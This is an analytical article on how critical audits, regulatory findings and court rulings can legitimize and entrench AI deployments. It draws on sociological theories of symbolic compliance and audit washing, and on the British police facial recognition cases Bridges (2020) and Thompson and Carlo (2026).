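# When critical outside review legitimizes and entrenches an AI deployment

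## What does it mean for a critical review to entrench an AI system?

External review of an AI system is its examination by people outside the organization that builds or runs it. Courts review systems when somebody sues, regulators when they investigate, and auditors, academics and safety testers under contract or on their own initiative. When a review finds serious fault, use of the system sometimes shrinks. In other cases, the system is used more widely a few years later and has a firmer legal basis. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether the criticism helps cause this outcome.

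In a hypothetical case, a city housing office uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. An outside auditor finds five defects: claimants aren't told that software scores them, staff have no written policy on when to overrule a score, nobody has measured error rates by ethnic group, the office keeps data too long, and claimants have no way to appeal. The office fixes all five within eight months. It then cites the audit in its next budget request and doubles the number of claims it scores, from 20,000 to 40,000 a year. The auditor may have both protected claimants and helped the office expand its use of the software.

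### The terms

An external review is an assessment of an AI system by a court, regulator, auditor, researcher or test team outside the organization that builds or runs it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes the usual distinction between internal audits, done by a firm's own staff, and external audits, done by independent auditors, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups and public bodies. Much of what people call auditing is internal. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. Over 66% of them were concepts or proposals.

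An adverse finding is a conclusion that the system, or the way its deployer uses it, is unlawful, unsafe, biased or inaccurate. (The deployer is the organization that uses the system, whether or not it developed it.) Such findings vary in severity. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor marks each obligation "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Google's report on the procedure explains that, under the law, either of the two lower marks should come with recommended steps for fixing the problem and a timetable.

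Repair lists suit curable defects, which the deployer can correct without changing the system's purpose or scale. All five faults in the housing case are curable. If the auditor had concluded that no software can tell fraud from hardship in such records, the office could not have fixed the fault and kept the system. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, makes a similar distinction. The attorney general must notify a violator in writing and wait 60 days before suing, and may not sue if the violator cures the fault in that time, documents the cure and changes its internal policies as needed to prevent a repeat. A violator that fails to cure faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it considers uncurable.

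Legitimation is the process by which courts, officials, customers or the public come to accept a practice as proper. Entrenchment is the process by which a deployment becomes harder to reverse. In *Entrenchment*, a book about wealth and political power, Starr (2019) uses the word for efforts to make changes that opponents will find difficult to undo, and notes that opponents sometimes do undo them. For AI deployments the word needs a slightly looser sense, because they can become entrenched without anyone planning it. The housing office, for example, may only want to get through its claims faster. A deployment can also become entrenched without being legitimized, as when a ten-year contract ties a city to a tool that nobody trusts.

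### Four outcomes of an adverse finding

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and sorted the resulting decisions into four groups: the owner repaired the system, changed nothing, abandoned it by choice, or abandoned it because a law or court required it. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time the study appeared. These groups show whether a system survived but not whether it grew afterward, and entrenchment depends on that growth. Dividing the outcomes into withdrawal, constraint, repair without expansion, and entrenchment would distinguish systems that grew from those that only survived.

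Withdrawal is the simplest outcome. In one of the cases Johnson and colleagues collected, a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of low-income residents. Constraint is a lasting reduction in where, on whom or for what a system runs. Something like it happens in American criminal courts with software that interprets mixed DNA samples. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases in which judges excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range covered by the laboratory's own tests, but the laboratories could go on using the software for other samples.

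The clearest example of repair in the 40 cases is a sepsis prediction model sold by the medical records company Epic and used at several hundred American hospitals. After independent investigators found flaws in it, Epic issued a second version with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Whether this counts as repair without expansion depends on how many hospitals then adopted the new version. Zalnieriute (2021) made an early claim of entrenchment in *Burning Bridges*, arguing that the British police's defeat in court over facial recognition "legitimizes such an expansion" of surveillance.

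An observer can tell the four apart by five signs, most of which appear in public records.

| Sign | Withdrawal | Constraint | Repair without expansion | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Falls to zero | Falls, or stops in some settings | Roughly level | Rises |
| People affected | None after the end date | Fewer people or fewer groups | Roughly the same | More people or new groups |
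| Contract | Cancellation or lapse | Shorter term or narrower scope | Same term | Renewal, longer term or added sites |
| Legal basis | Ban or loss of authority | Authority with new limits | Same authority, gap closed | New law, policy or ruling in favor of the use |
| Burden of proof | On anyone who wants the system back | On the deployer, for uses beyond the limits | Unchanged | Heavier on the challenger |

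A shift in the burden of proof is the least visible of these signs and perhaps the most durable. The Texas act presumes that a company used reasonable care, so a challenger must show that it did not. Courts can create a similar advantage without a statute. In *United States v. Anderson*, as Jin and colleagues report, the judge treated a DNA tool's compliance with published standards as a factor in favor of admitting its results.

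The signs can also conflict. If the housing office scored fewer claims but did so under a new city ordinance, its system would be smaller but harder to remove. The answer can also depend on when one looks, since many of the owners in Johnson's cases tried repair first and abandoned the system later. It also depends on what is counted. Dozens of American police departments used the crime-prediction product PredPol, and the study counts such a product as abandoned if even one user dropped it. The study also selected cases partly for how well the public record documented them. This counting rule and the selection of cases make 24 out of 40 a poor guide to how often criticism ends a deployment.

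In a case outside the four, a deployer may ignore the finding, as Jordan's government appears to have done with an algorithm that allocates cash aid. If use of the system then grows, it grows despite the review and gains no legitimacy from it.

### The counterfactual problem

Even if the housing office's use of the system doubled after the audit, that would be weak evidence that the audit caused the increase. The office may already have planned to expand, or the vendor may have cut its price. Auditors and litigants also tend to pick systems that are large or growing, so use would often grow after a review even if reviews had no effect. Judging the audit's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

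Several neighboring cities that bought the same software in the same year, each scored 20,000 claims, and had no audit would offer a useful comparison. If they also reached 40,000, as the audited office did, the audit probably made no difference to volume. If they stayed at 20,000, the audit may well have helped the office expand its use of the software. If they reached 60,000, the audit seems to have slowed growth, although anyone looking only at the audited office would see use double and suspect entrenchment. Real comparisons are rarely this clear, because cities differ and the neighbors may have read the audit and repaired their own systems.

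Whether a critical review entrenched a system also depends on what we compare it with. Comparing it with no review can show that external review entrenches a system. To show that the criticism itself does so, a stronger and stranger claim, we must also compare it with a favorable review, because a clean audit might have supported the budget request even better.

A system's legal footing is hard to quantify, but court records can document how a critical review contributed to it. A later court may approve a system by relying on repairs that an earlier court prompted. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, traces British police guidance in this way from a 2020 court defeat to a later court victory. Such a record shows that the review led to changes the later court relied on, but not that the court would have rejected the system without them.

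The reasons organizations give for their decisions are less reliable than they look. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents and suspected that owners had other motives for dropping an algorithm, such as shareholder pressure or financial projections. Similarly, a deployer that cites a review when it expands may have several reasons and be citing the one that sounds best.

Improved audit results are similarly hard to interpret. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, compared the first two rounds of Digital Services Act audits and found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages alone don't show whether results improved because platforms fixed their faults, learned what auditors look for, or changed auditors. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X replaced FTI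 Consulting with BDO after receiving relatively critical opinions.

### How audit washing differs

Audit washing, a related idea that has had far more attention, is the use of a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is acceptable. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warned that AI auditing would turn into audit washing unless auditors became more independent and standards more specific. Their full text, the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, describes the harm as false assurance. A bad audit is at best meaningless, and at worst it creates a "permission structure" around a poorly designed system, because the company can take credit for scrutiny that never properly took place.

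Goodman and Trehu trace the weakness to four questions that audit laws tend to leave open: who conducts the audit, what it examines, why, and by what standard. For instance, the hiring software company HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Goodman and Trehu argue that even a sound standard has a drawback, because companies aim to meet whatever the auditor measures and do no more.

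Jin and colleagues later provided more detailed evidence by examining five laboratories' tests of DNA software against a national standard. They judged that all five could count as compliant, though all fell short of the standard's goals. Under the standard, errors found in testing are meant to lead to limits on the software's use, but the laboratories avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. A judge deciding whether to exclude results from outside the tested range therefore has less information. Because the laboratories were testing their own tools, these studies are a good example of audit washing but hardly illustrate external review.

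Audit washing involves a favorable or empty review, whereas entrenchment through criticism requires one that reports real faults. More independent auditors and tighter standards should reduce audit washing, but they would not help in the housing office case, where the auditor was already independent and thorough.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with an 89-page report, in which the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook said it would not make every change they called for, and it had no obligation to. Although the report was critical, Goodman and Trehu saw a risk of audit washing, because a company can gain credit for submitting to criticism that has no consequences.

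Sloane argued in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, a 2021 opinion piece, that audits can become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimize technologies that should not exist because they rest on pseudoscience. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) explains why. Auditors of hiring software usually test a narrow set of measures that the developer chose in advance, most often whether results differ by race or gender. Some of this software is meant to infer trustworthiness from a video of the applicant's face. A bias audit can show that it treats men and women alike without testing whether faces reveal trustworthiness at all.

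This argument applies to critical audits as well as favorable ones. An auditor who finds that the face-reading software scores women too low, and recommends better training data, has accepted the software's premise. The company can make the correction and truthfully report that it answered its critics. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) takes the argument furthest, claiming that equal accuracy across groups would leave facial recognition just as objectionable and that reform "often functions politically as legitimacy". This may be right as a moral objection to the technology, but it is difficult to test as an account of what reviews do, since any repair would seem to confirm it.

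### Review working as intended

On a much simpler reading of the housing case, an outsider found five faults, the office corrected them, and the city council then had better grounds for trusting the system. If the system does some good, one would hope to see the repaired version used more widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) builds on this idea in a program for auditing the leading AI developers, with audits that are intended to produce confidence. Independent auditors with access to non-public information would state how much confidence their evidence warrants, and would keep checking as systems change.

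Defenders of review can also point to its consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), summarizing a survey of audits outside academia, says these audits often lead to significant sanctions and changes, such as the British data regulator's fine on TikTok for misusing children's data. The Epic sepsis model changed substantially under outside criticism. Several organizations that restricted the sale or use of facial recognition cited Gender Shades, an audit that measured how much the accuracy of commercial products varied by race and gender.

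Entrenchment therefore describes what happened to a deployment. Whether it is bad depends largely on whether the repair fixed the actual fault and whether the new trust stays within what the reviewer examined. If the housing auditor checked the software on housing claims and the office later uses it for disability claims too, the audit is no reason to trust the second use, even if the office made all five corrections faithfully.

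## Why can criticism make an institution look more legitimate?

Sociologists were studying how institutions survive criticism well before anyone audited an algorithm. Much of the argument about AI reviews draws on their studies of a British nuclear inquiry, American schools and hospitals, the spread of auditing in Britain, US employment law and French management books. The studies differ on how criticism helps an institution and on whether anyone has to intend this effect. None of them was about AI, so applying them to it involves some guesswork.

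### Narrowing the question

In 1976 British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, was planning a plant called THORP at Windscale, on England's northwest coast, to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, an industry body, gave the chronology in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Bulletin*. The company applied separately for the less contentious parts of its plans and got outline permission for them on March 1, 1977. On March 25 the minister, Peter Shore, took over the decision on THORP and ordered a public inquiry. Mr Justice Parker heard evidence from June 14 to November 4, helped by two specialists, one of them a radiobiologist who had chaired the international commission on radiation protection.

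Some objectors disputed the plant's safety, but many asked whether Britain should commit itself to an economy that traded in plutonium, and whether the public could trust the nuclear industry's account of where it was heading. Parker recommended approval in 1978 and Parliament agreed. Wynne, who had taken part as an objector, explains in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982) how the inquiry could reach that result and leave these wider questions largely unanswered.

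Parker ran the inquiry much like a trial. Witnesses gave evidence, opponents cross-examined them, and the judge decided which claims the evidence supported. A worry therefore counted only if somebody turned it into a claim that evidence could settle. Distrust of the industry's plans became a dispute about, say, the radiation dose to people who ate local fish, on which the company had better data. Worries that nobody could restate this way looked like emotion, or like politics that belonged elsewhere. Once Parker had settled the factual disputes, approval seemed to follow from the facts, although it had depended heavily on which questions the inquiry took up. Wynne calls this a ritual because it publicly affirmed that experts and judges can resolve such conflicts by reason. The objectors' months of cross-examination made the result more convincing.

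A review of the housing office's fraud software could go the same way. Claimants might object to being treated as suspects, but the auditor would measure whether the software wrongly flags some ethnic groups more often. The report would then cover error rates and leave out the claimants' objection. Sloane's complaint that bias audits leave a product's premise untested is a version of this argument. If Wynne is right, objections about purpose should be common in submissions to a review but rare in its findings. A researcher could check this by comparing the two.

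Windscale can also be read more generously. A judge has no special authority to decide what kind of economy Britain should have, and Parliament did debate the plant. Parker also found for the company, so the case shows how an institution can gain from giving its critics a hearing, but not that it can gain from an adverse finding.

Research on discrimination narrowed in a similar way, though no judge required it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies back to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. No civil rights statute yet protected the victims, so the groups relied on persuasion, and some met with the organizations they had audited to discuss the results. In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large studies in which people posed as tenants and buyers.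 Community groups helped run these studies, and the results influenced federal policy.

But universities gave researchers little reward for such partnerships, and social scientists came to expect tighter controls. Researchers moved from human testers, who never match exactly, to fictitious applications with résumés that can differ only in the name. In one well-known study, a small team answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each. This was better science in some respects, but it covered less. Of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial discrimination happens after the invitation to interview. Many researchers also began sending the contrasting résumés to different employers. Cherry and Bendick, two historians of the method, call the result "villainy without villains", because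 this design can measure discrimination in a whole market but can't identify an employer who discriminates.

Algorithmic audits usually examine a named system, but many cover only part of the process. A hiring tool's scores can pass an audit even if the managers who receive its shortlist discriminate against people on it. Deployers and auditors also argue over which conditions to test. After the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's face recognition had matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon objected that the testers had set the confidence threshold at 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for public safety work, but 80% was the product's default. An audit on Amazon's terms would have tested the product at the recommended setting, which may not be the one police departments use.

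A loose public complaint can even end in official clearance. In 2019 an entrepreneur reported on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, though they shared all their assets, and many others described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator investigated and, as Vecchione and colleagues note, eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The regulator may well have been right, but Apple now had an official clearance that it had lacked before the complaint.

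### Structures that stand in for results

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that elaborate rules, offices and programs survive in organizations because they bring legitimacy, even though researchers kept finding that people largely ignored them in their daily work. Their argument drew mostly on schools, hospitals and large firms.

A society develops beliefs about what a properly run hospital or school should have, such as certified staff or a personnel department. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they are true. An organization that adopts the expected structures gets money and support more easily. But general rules often fit the work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. So managers let the work diverge from the official structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and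 they avoid measuring results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Insiders and outsiders stay confident in the organization by assuming good faith and overlooking anomalies.

An organization can respond to such inconsistencies by promising reform, but Meyer and Rowan argue that this admits its present structure is improper. A deployer facing an adverse finding therefore has good reason to turn promises into visible structures quickly. The housing office could introduce the notice to claimants, the written policy on overruling scores and the appeal route within months, while staff went on accepting nearly every score.

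Their argument also suggests that new policies protect an institution best when its output is hard to check. Customers and governments can inspect a car, they point out, and a court can discredit it, but legal action can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. By the same reasoning, new policies would probably do little to protect a license plate reader that misreads plates, because anyone can compare its output with the plate. A fraud score is harder to check, because the office mostly investigates the claims that the software flags and learns little about the rest.

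In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power applied similar reasoning to the reviewers. During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. An auditor can't recheck every transaction or every patient's care, and so mostly examines the organization's own system of control, checking whether procedures exist and whether records show that staff followed them. Organizations respond by producing the records. People who can't inspect the work themselves then take the auditor's signature as assurance of its quality, although the auditor examined mainly the paperwork. Power also noticed that scandals seldom discredit auditing itself. When a company collapses after an auditor approved its accounts, people blame that auditor and demand stricter audits.

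Reviewers of a large AI system face the same limits on their time. They are likely to examine risk registers, sign-off procedures and logs, and to find fault with those. The deployer improves them and the next review is more favorable, but nobody has learned whether the system's decisions got better. Unlike audit washing, this can happen even when the auditor is independent and strict. Power also described colonization, which Meyer and Rowan say less about, where an audit changes the work a great deal because staff start working toward whatever the auditor measures. This would be real change, though it might not be the change the critics wanted.

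### How a compliance office becomes evidence

Decoupled structures matter more once judges start to trust them. Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied this in American employment after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but didn't specify how employers should comply. Employers set up antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these worked, but others were symbolic compliance, which means visibly following a rule while changing little of the conduct it targets. An equal opportunity office with no authority over the managers who hire and fire is one example.

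Such structures spread until most people saw them as normal. Employers' lawyers told clients that the structures protected against lawsuits, then cited them in court. Judges, most of whom had led organizations or represented large ones, came to treat having a policy as a sign of fair treatment. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

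For *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Their search of a legal database produced 34,578 district court and 16,604 appeals court opinions. They put each set in date order and took every fiftieth opinion, moving to the next if it hadn't decided the merits of a claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then coded the opinions for 45 types of structure. For each structure, they recorded whether the judge mentioned it, whether the judge thought it relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and whether the judge deferred to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the structure was adequate.

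Both relevance and deference increased over the period. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. Part of the increase may have come from employers having more structures to cite by the 1990s.

Some of the deference was blatant. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court faulted a dismissed employee for not using the grievance procedure, though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the harassment policy required the plaintiff to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this but still counted the policy in the employer's favor, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

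Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to ask who won. In the average opinion the judge deferred to 0.40 structures, examined and approved 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20. About half of the structures that figured in judges' reasoning, then, got no real examination, and judges rejected nearly half of those they did examine. (Judges probably look hardest at structures that plaintiffs attack, so the rejection rate may be unusually high.)

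Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred, after controlling for the plaintiff's sex, race, occupation and backing, and for the court, the type of claim and the year. The association was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs. This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already favors the employer may cite its grievance procedure as a convenient reason, and it is hard to distinguish the two explanations with a regression on written opinions.

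The parallel with AI seems fairly close. Laws on automated decisions use phrases such as "reasonable care" and leave deployers to interpret them. An adverse finding might even speed up the process Edelman describes, because the reviewer supplies a list of the missing structures. If a claimant later sues the housing office, the office's lawyers can point to the overrule policy and the appeal route, and a judge who can't see how the software reaches its scores may accept them. Benefit claimants also have little power as plaintiffs. One could test this by counting how often courts cite the existence of human review or an impact assessment, and how often they cite evidence that either caught any errors.

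### Criticism that an institution can use

Boltanski and Chiapello's *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, published in French in 1999, compares management books of the 1960s with those of the 1990s to explain how French capitalism survived the revolt of May 1968. They argue that capitalism can't supply its own moral justification. People need some reason beyond wages to commit to it, and its critics are a good source of such reasons.

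In 1968, trade unions attacked poverty and exploitation, while students and intellectuals attacked hierarchy and deadening work. Boltanski and Chiapello call these the social critique and the artistic critique. Employers first answered the unions with higher pay and more job security. This was expensive and didn't restore order, so from the mid-1970s they turned to the artistic critique and offered autonomy, flexible hours and work organized in projects. Many workers wanted these changes, but the changes also weakened the job security that the unions had won. By the 1990s, management writers were praising freedom and creativity in language close to that of the 1968 protesters.

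Boltanski and Chiapello distinguish between corrective and radical criticism of the tests, such as exams and job interviews, that decide who gets what in much of social life. Corrective criticism accepts a test and asks for it to be fairer, while radical criticism rejects the test. Somebody who shows that an exam favors rich children, and gets the questions changed, also strengthens the claim of everyone who passes to deserve what they get. Similarly, an auditor who gets a fraud score recalibrated makes the score look more legitimate. Boltanski and Chiapello add that when critics make a test stricter, powerful people often move to arrangements that nobody is watching yet. A deployer might respond to strict rules on scoring software by switching to a tool that the rules don't cover.

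If this is right, we would expect deployers to adopt criticisms that improve their systems or are easy to satisfy, and to resist those that threaten the deployment's purpose. That is plausible, but the evidence behind the theory is indirect. It comes from management books, which record what consultants and executives told managers to do, and French workplaces may have changed much less than the books did.

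### Ritual, self-interest or learning

These accounts make different assumptions about the people involved. Wynne's judge can be entirely sincere, and the ritual probably works better if he is. Meyer and Rowan also rely on good faith, since decoupling would be hard to sustain if everybody were pretending. Boltanski and Chiapello give self-interest a larger role, because employers in their history dropped one concession when it became expensive and chose another. Edelman's account allows for both motives, since employers' lawyers had clients to protect but judges gained nothing obvious from trusting a grievance procedure. The finding about liberal judges is more consistent with a mental shortcut than with political sympathy for employers, and Krieger and colleagues suggest that busy judges take a policy as a sign that an employer is rational and fair.

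A less suspicious explanation is that organizations sometimes learn from criticism. Meyer and Rowan's account allows for this, since a practice can be a myth in their sense and also work. We can distinguish learning from symbolic compliance by whether the work changes. Suppose the housing office's staff overruled 2% of fraud scores before the new policy. If they still overrule 2% a year later, and as many innocent claimants face investigation, the policy was mostly symbolic. If they overrule 15% and wrongful investigations have fallen by half, the office learned something. Self-interest is harder to separate from learning, because an office may fix its errors to win a bigger budget. The difference might show in the faults the auditor missed, which an office that had learned would also look for and repair.

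### Do these theories fit every outcome?

Critics of this literature object that it can explain anything after the fact. If a deployment grows after an adverse finding, the criticism legitimized it. If it shrinks, the criticism was too radical to absorb, or the institution gave up one product to protect the rest. If nothing changes, the organization decoupled its promises from its work. A theory that fits all of these outcomes is little help in predicting which one will occur. The choice of cases makes this worse, because Wynne wrote about an inquiry that approved the plant, and Boltanski and Chiapello wrote about a system that plainly survived its critics.

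Some of the theorists see gaps in these theories. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power writes that theories of legitimacy explain well why organizations adopt dubious practices, but explain less well how organizations adopt them and why auditing keeps growing despite so much criticism. Power looks for the answer in the audit trail, the routine production of records inside organizations. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

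Researchers can answer that question by measuring structures and conduct separately. In a 2006 study that Krieger and colleagues summarize, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared ways employers tried to increase the number of women and minorities in management. Agreements with the federal contracting office that set goals and timetables were effective. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, and some may have done harm. The successful measures had tangible goals, and somebody would hold the employer accountable for meeting them.

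In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would find and report their own violations. Among these, facilities were more likely to follow through with better compliance if they were under heavy regulatory surveillance or had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. Self-policing was voluntary, so unmeasured differences between facilities may explain some of this. Still, the variation in follow-through weakens the view that such commitments are purely symbolic.

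For AI reviews, these studies suggest that an adverse finding is more likely to lead to real repair if inspections continue afterward, and that a promise made under threat deserves more doubt than a voluntary one. The result about poor records is less encouraging, since reviewers often target the deployers with the worst records. Neither study tracked whether the organizations that really improved later expanded.

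## What happens after a court finds an AI deployment unlawful?

British police forces lost a major court case over live facial recognition in 2020, greatly expanded their use of it, and won the next major case in 2026. The technology uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The court records show which faults the judges found in 2020, how the police fixed them, and how the later judges relied on those fixes. It is harder to establish whether the police would have expanded its use just as fast without the 2020 loss, though a few comparisons help.

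### The defeat in 2020

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition. The force used it about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who wasn't on a watchlist, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defense exhibition the following March. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), found for him on three of his five grounds.

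| Ground of appeal | Result | What would cure the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rules too vague to satisfy the right to private life | Bridges won | Clear criteria for watchlists and locations |
| Intrusion out of proportion to the benefits | Bridges lost | No fault found; a win might have required less use, or none |
| Inadequate data protection impact assessment | Bridges won | A new assessment, once the rules are clear |
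| Inadequate policy document on sensitive data | Bridges lost | No fault found; both deployments predated the relevant act |
| Failure to check the software for racial or sex bias | Bridges won | Reasonable steps to test it |

The first two grounds come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which requires public rules clear enough to stop officers from acting arbitrarily. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefits must justify the intrusion, however clear the rules are.

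The judges accepted that a force's published policies can count as law for this purpose, so the police didn't necessarily need a new statute. But the South Wales policies left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which in the judges' view could cover anyone who interested the police. On locations, the force's lawyer could point to little more than a statement that the force had tried the technology at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. That statement didn't limit where the force could use it in future.

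The impact assessment failed because the judges found that the system breached Article 8. The assessment was based on the assumption that the system complied, so it missed the risks that followed from the vague rules.

The equality duty requires public authorities to consider possible discrimination before they adopt a policy and while they carry it out. South Wales Police had never checked the software for bias, either directly or through an independent tester, and for commercial reasons the supplier wouldn't release details of its training data. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, but he could count only the people who had triggered an alert, because the system deleted everyone else's data. The Court of Appeal stressed that the duty concerns process, and noted in its summary that there was no clear evidence of bias in this software.

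The force could therefore fix all three faults without using fewer cameras, by writing better rules, redoing the assessment and having the software tested. The judges declined to design the new policies, but they gave some fairly useful hints. They suggested that clear rules on who goes on a watchlist might largely settle where to put cameras. They also suggested that the instant deletion of unmatched faces should be required, not just described, and that the government could amend its national code on surveillance cameras to make forces' policies consistent.

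The remedy was mild. Both sides agreed that a declaration of unlawfulness would be enough, and the judges preferred the wording that South Wales Police had proposed. The force didn't appeal, and its chief constable, Matt Jukes, called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with".

If Bridges had won on proportionality, the police would have found the ruling much harder to work around. A Dutch court had relied on that kind of balancing six months earlier when it ruled against SyRI, a government fraud-detection system. But the judges in *Bridges* thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on each passer-by was negligible. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a very slight impact doesn't carry more weight because other people experience it too, and that the balance was "not a question of simple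 multiplication". On this reasoning, a police force can scan many more faces without having to show a proportionate increase in benefit.

This part of the judgment is weaker than it looks, though. The judges said they did not strictly need to decide the point, because the police had already lost under Article 8. They also said it might be right to weigh the effect on everybody if a challenge were to a general policy rather than just two deployments.

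### Repairing the rules

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, revised the national camera code. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, issued guidance on live facial recognition. The College told forces to set criteria for watchlists and locations. South Wales Police paused its use of live facial recognition and resumed it in 2023 after an independent test of the software.

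London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) became the heaviest user of facial recognition, and its policy still had gaps. On February 23, 2024, its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. According to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, they held him for more than 20 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents. That May, he and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, asked the High Court to review the Met's policy.

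Big Brother Watch reports that the Met then promised a thorough review that would take the claimants' arguments into account. The Met's commissioner accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed" and that people could read it as allowing a "permissive approach". On September 11, 2024, the Met adopted a new policy that no longer allowed watchlists to include broad categories of people at "risk of harm", victims, or associates of other people on the list.

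The new policy allows the Met to use live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as those for major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. Each of these situations has its own rules on watchlists and locations. A senior officer must authorize each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest.

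The hotspot rule matters most for the scale of use. According to William Page, a legal academic writing for the media law blog Inforrm, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for the local police command, and officers also draw on "operational experience". Because the test is relative, it would keep producing hotspots in every part of London even if crime fell by half. But it excludes many busy places, and officers must still justify each deployment.

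On April 21, 2026, the High Court upheld the policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The claimants had argued that the phrase "operational experience" let officers follow their instincts. The judges read the phrase as meaning the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, which officers apply alongside crime data. They found the policy's criteria and safeguards materially different from those in *Bridges* because the policy now answered the questions of who and where.

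The judges considered only the revised policy, not the one in force when officers stopped Thompson. The lawsuit had helped bring about the improvements to the policy, and it failed because of them. The case is a clear example of criticism giving a deployment firmer legal footing. Review also worked, in that the Met removed some vague categories from its watchlists and paid Thompson a settlement for his treatment.

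### What the second case didn't test

The claimants argued only that the Met's policy still gave officers too much discretion over where, why and on whom to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the technology is unlawful in principle, that the police lack the power to use it, that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. They also did not challenge the use of the cameras at major public events or in protective security operations.

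Their choice is understandable, because that argument had won in 2020 and the same two barristers represented both Bridges and Thompson. But it targeted the fault that the police had since done most to repair. Proportionality might have been a more promising argument against a general policy, given what the judges in *Bridges* said about weighing the effect on everybody. It might well have failed too, since the High Court rejected the claim that the technology had become materially more intrusive since 2020.

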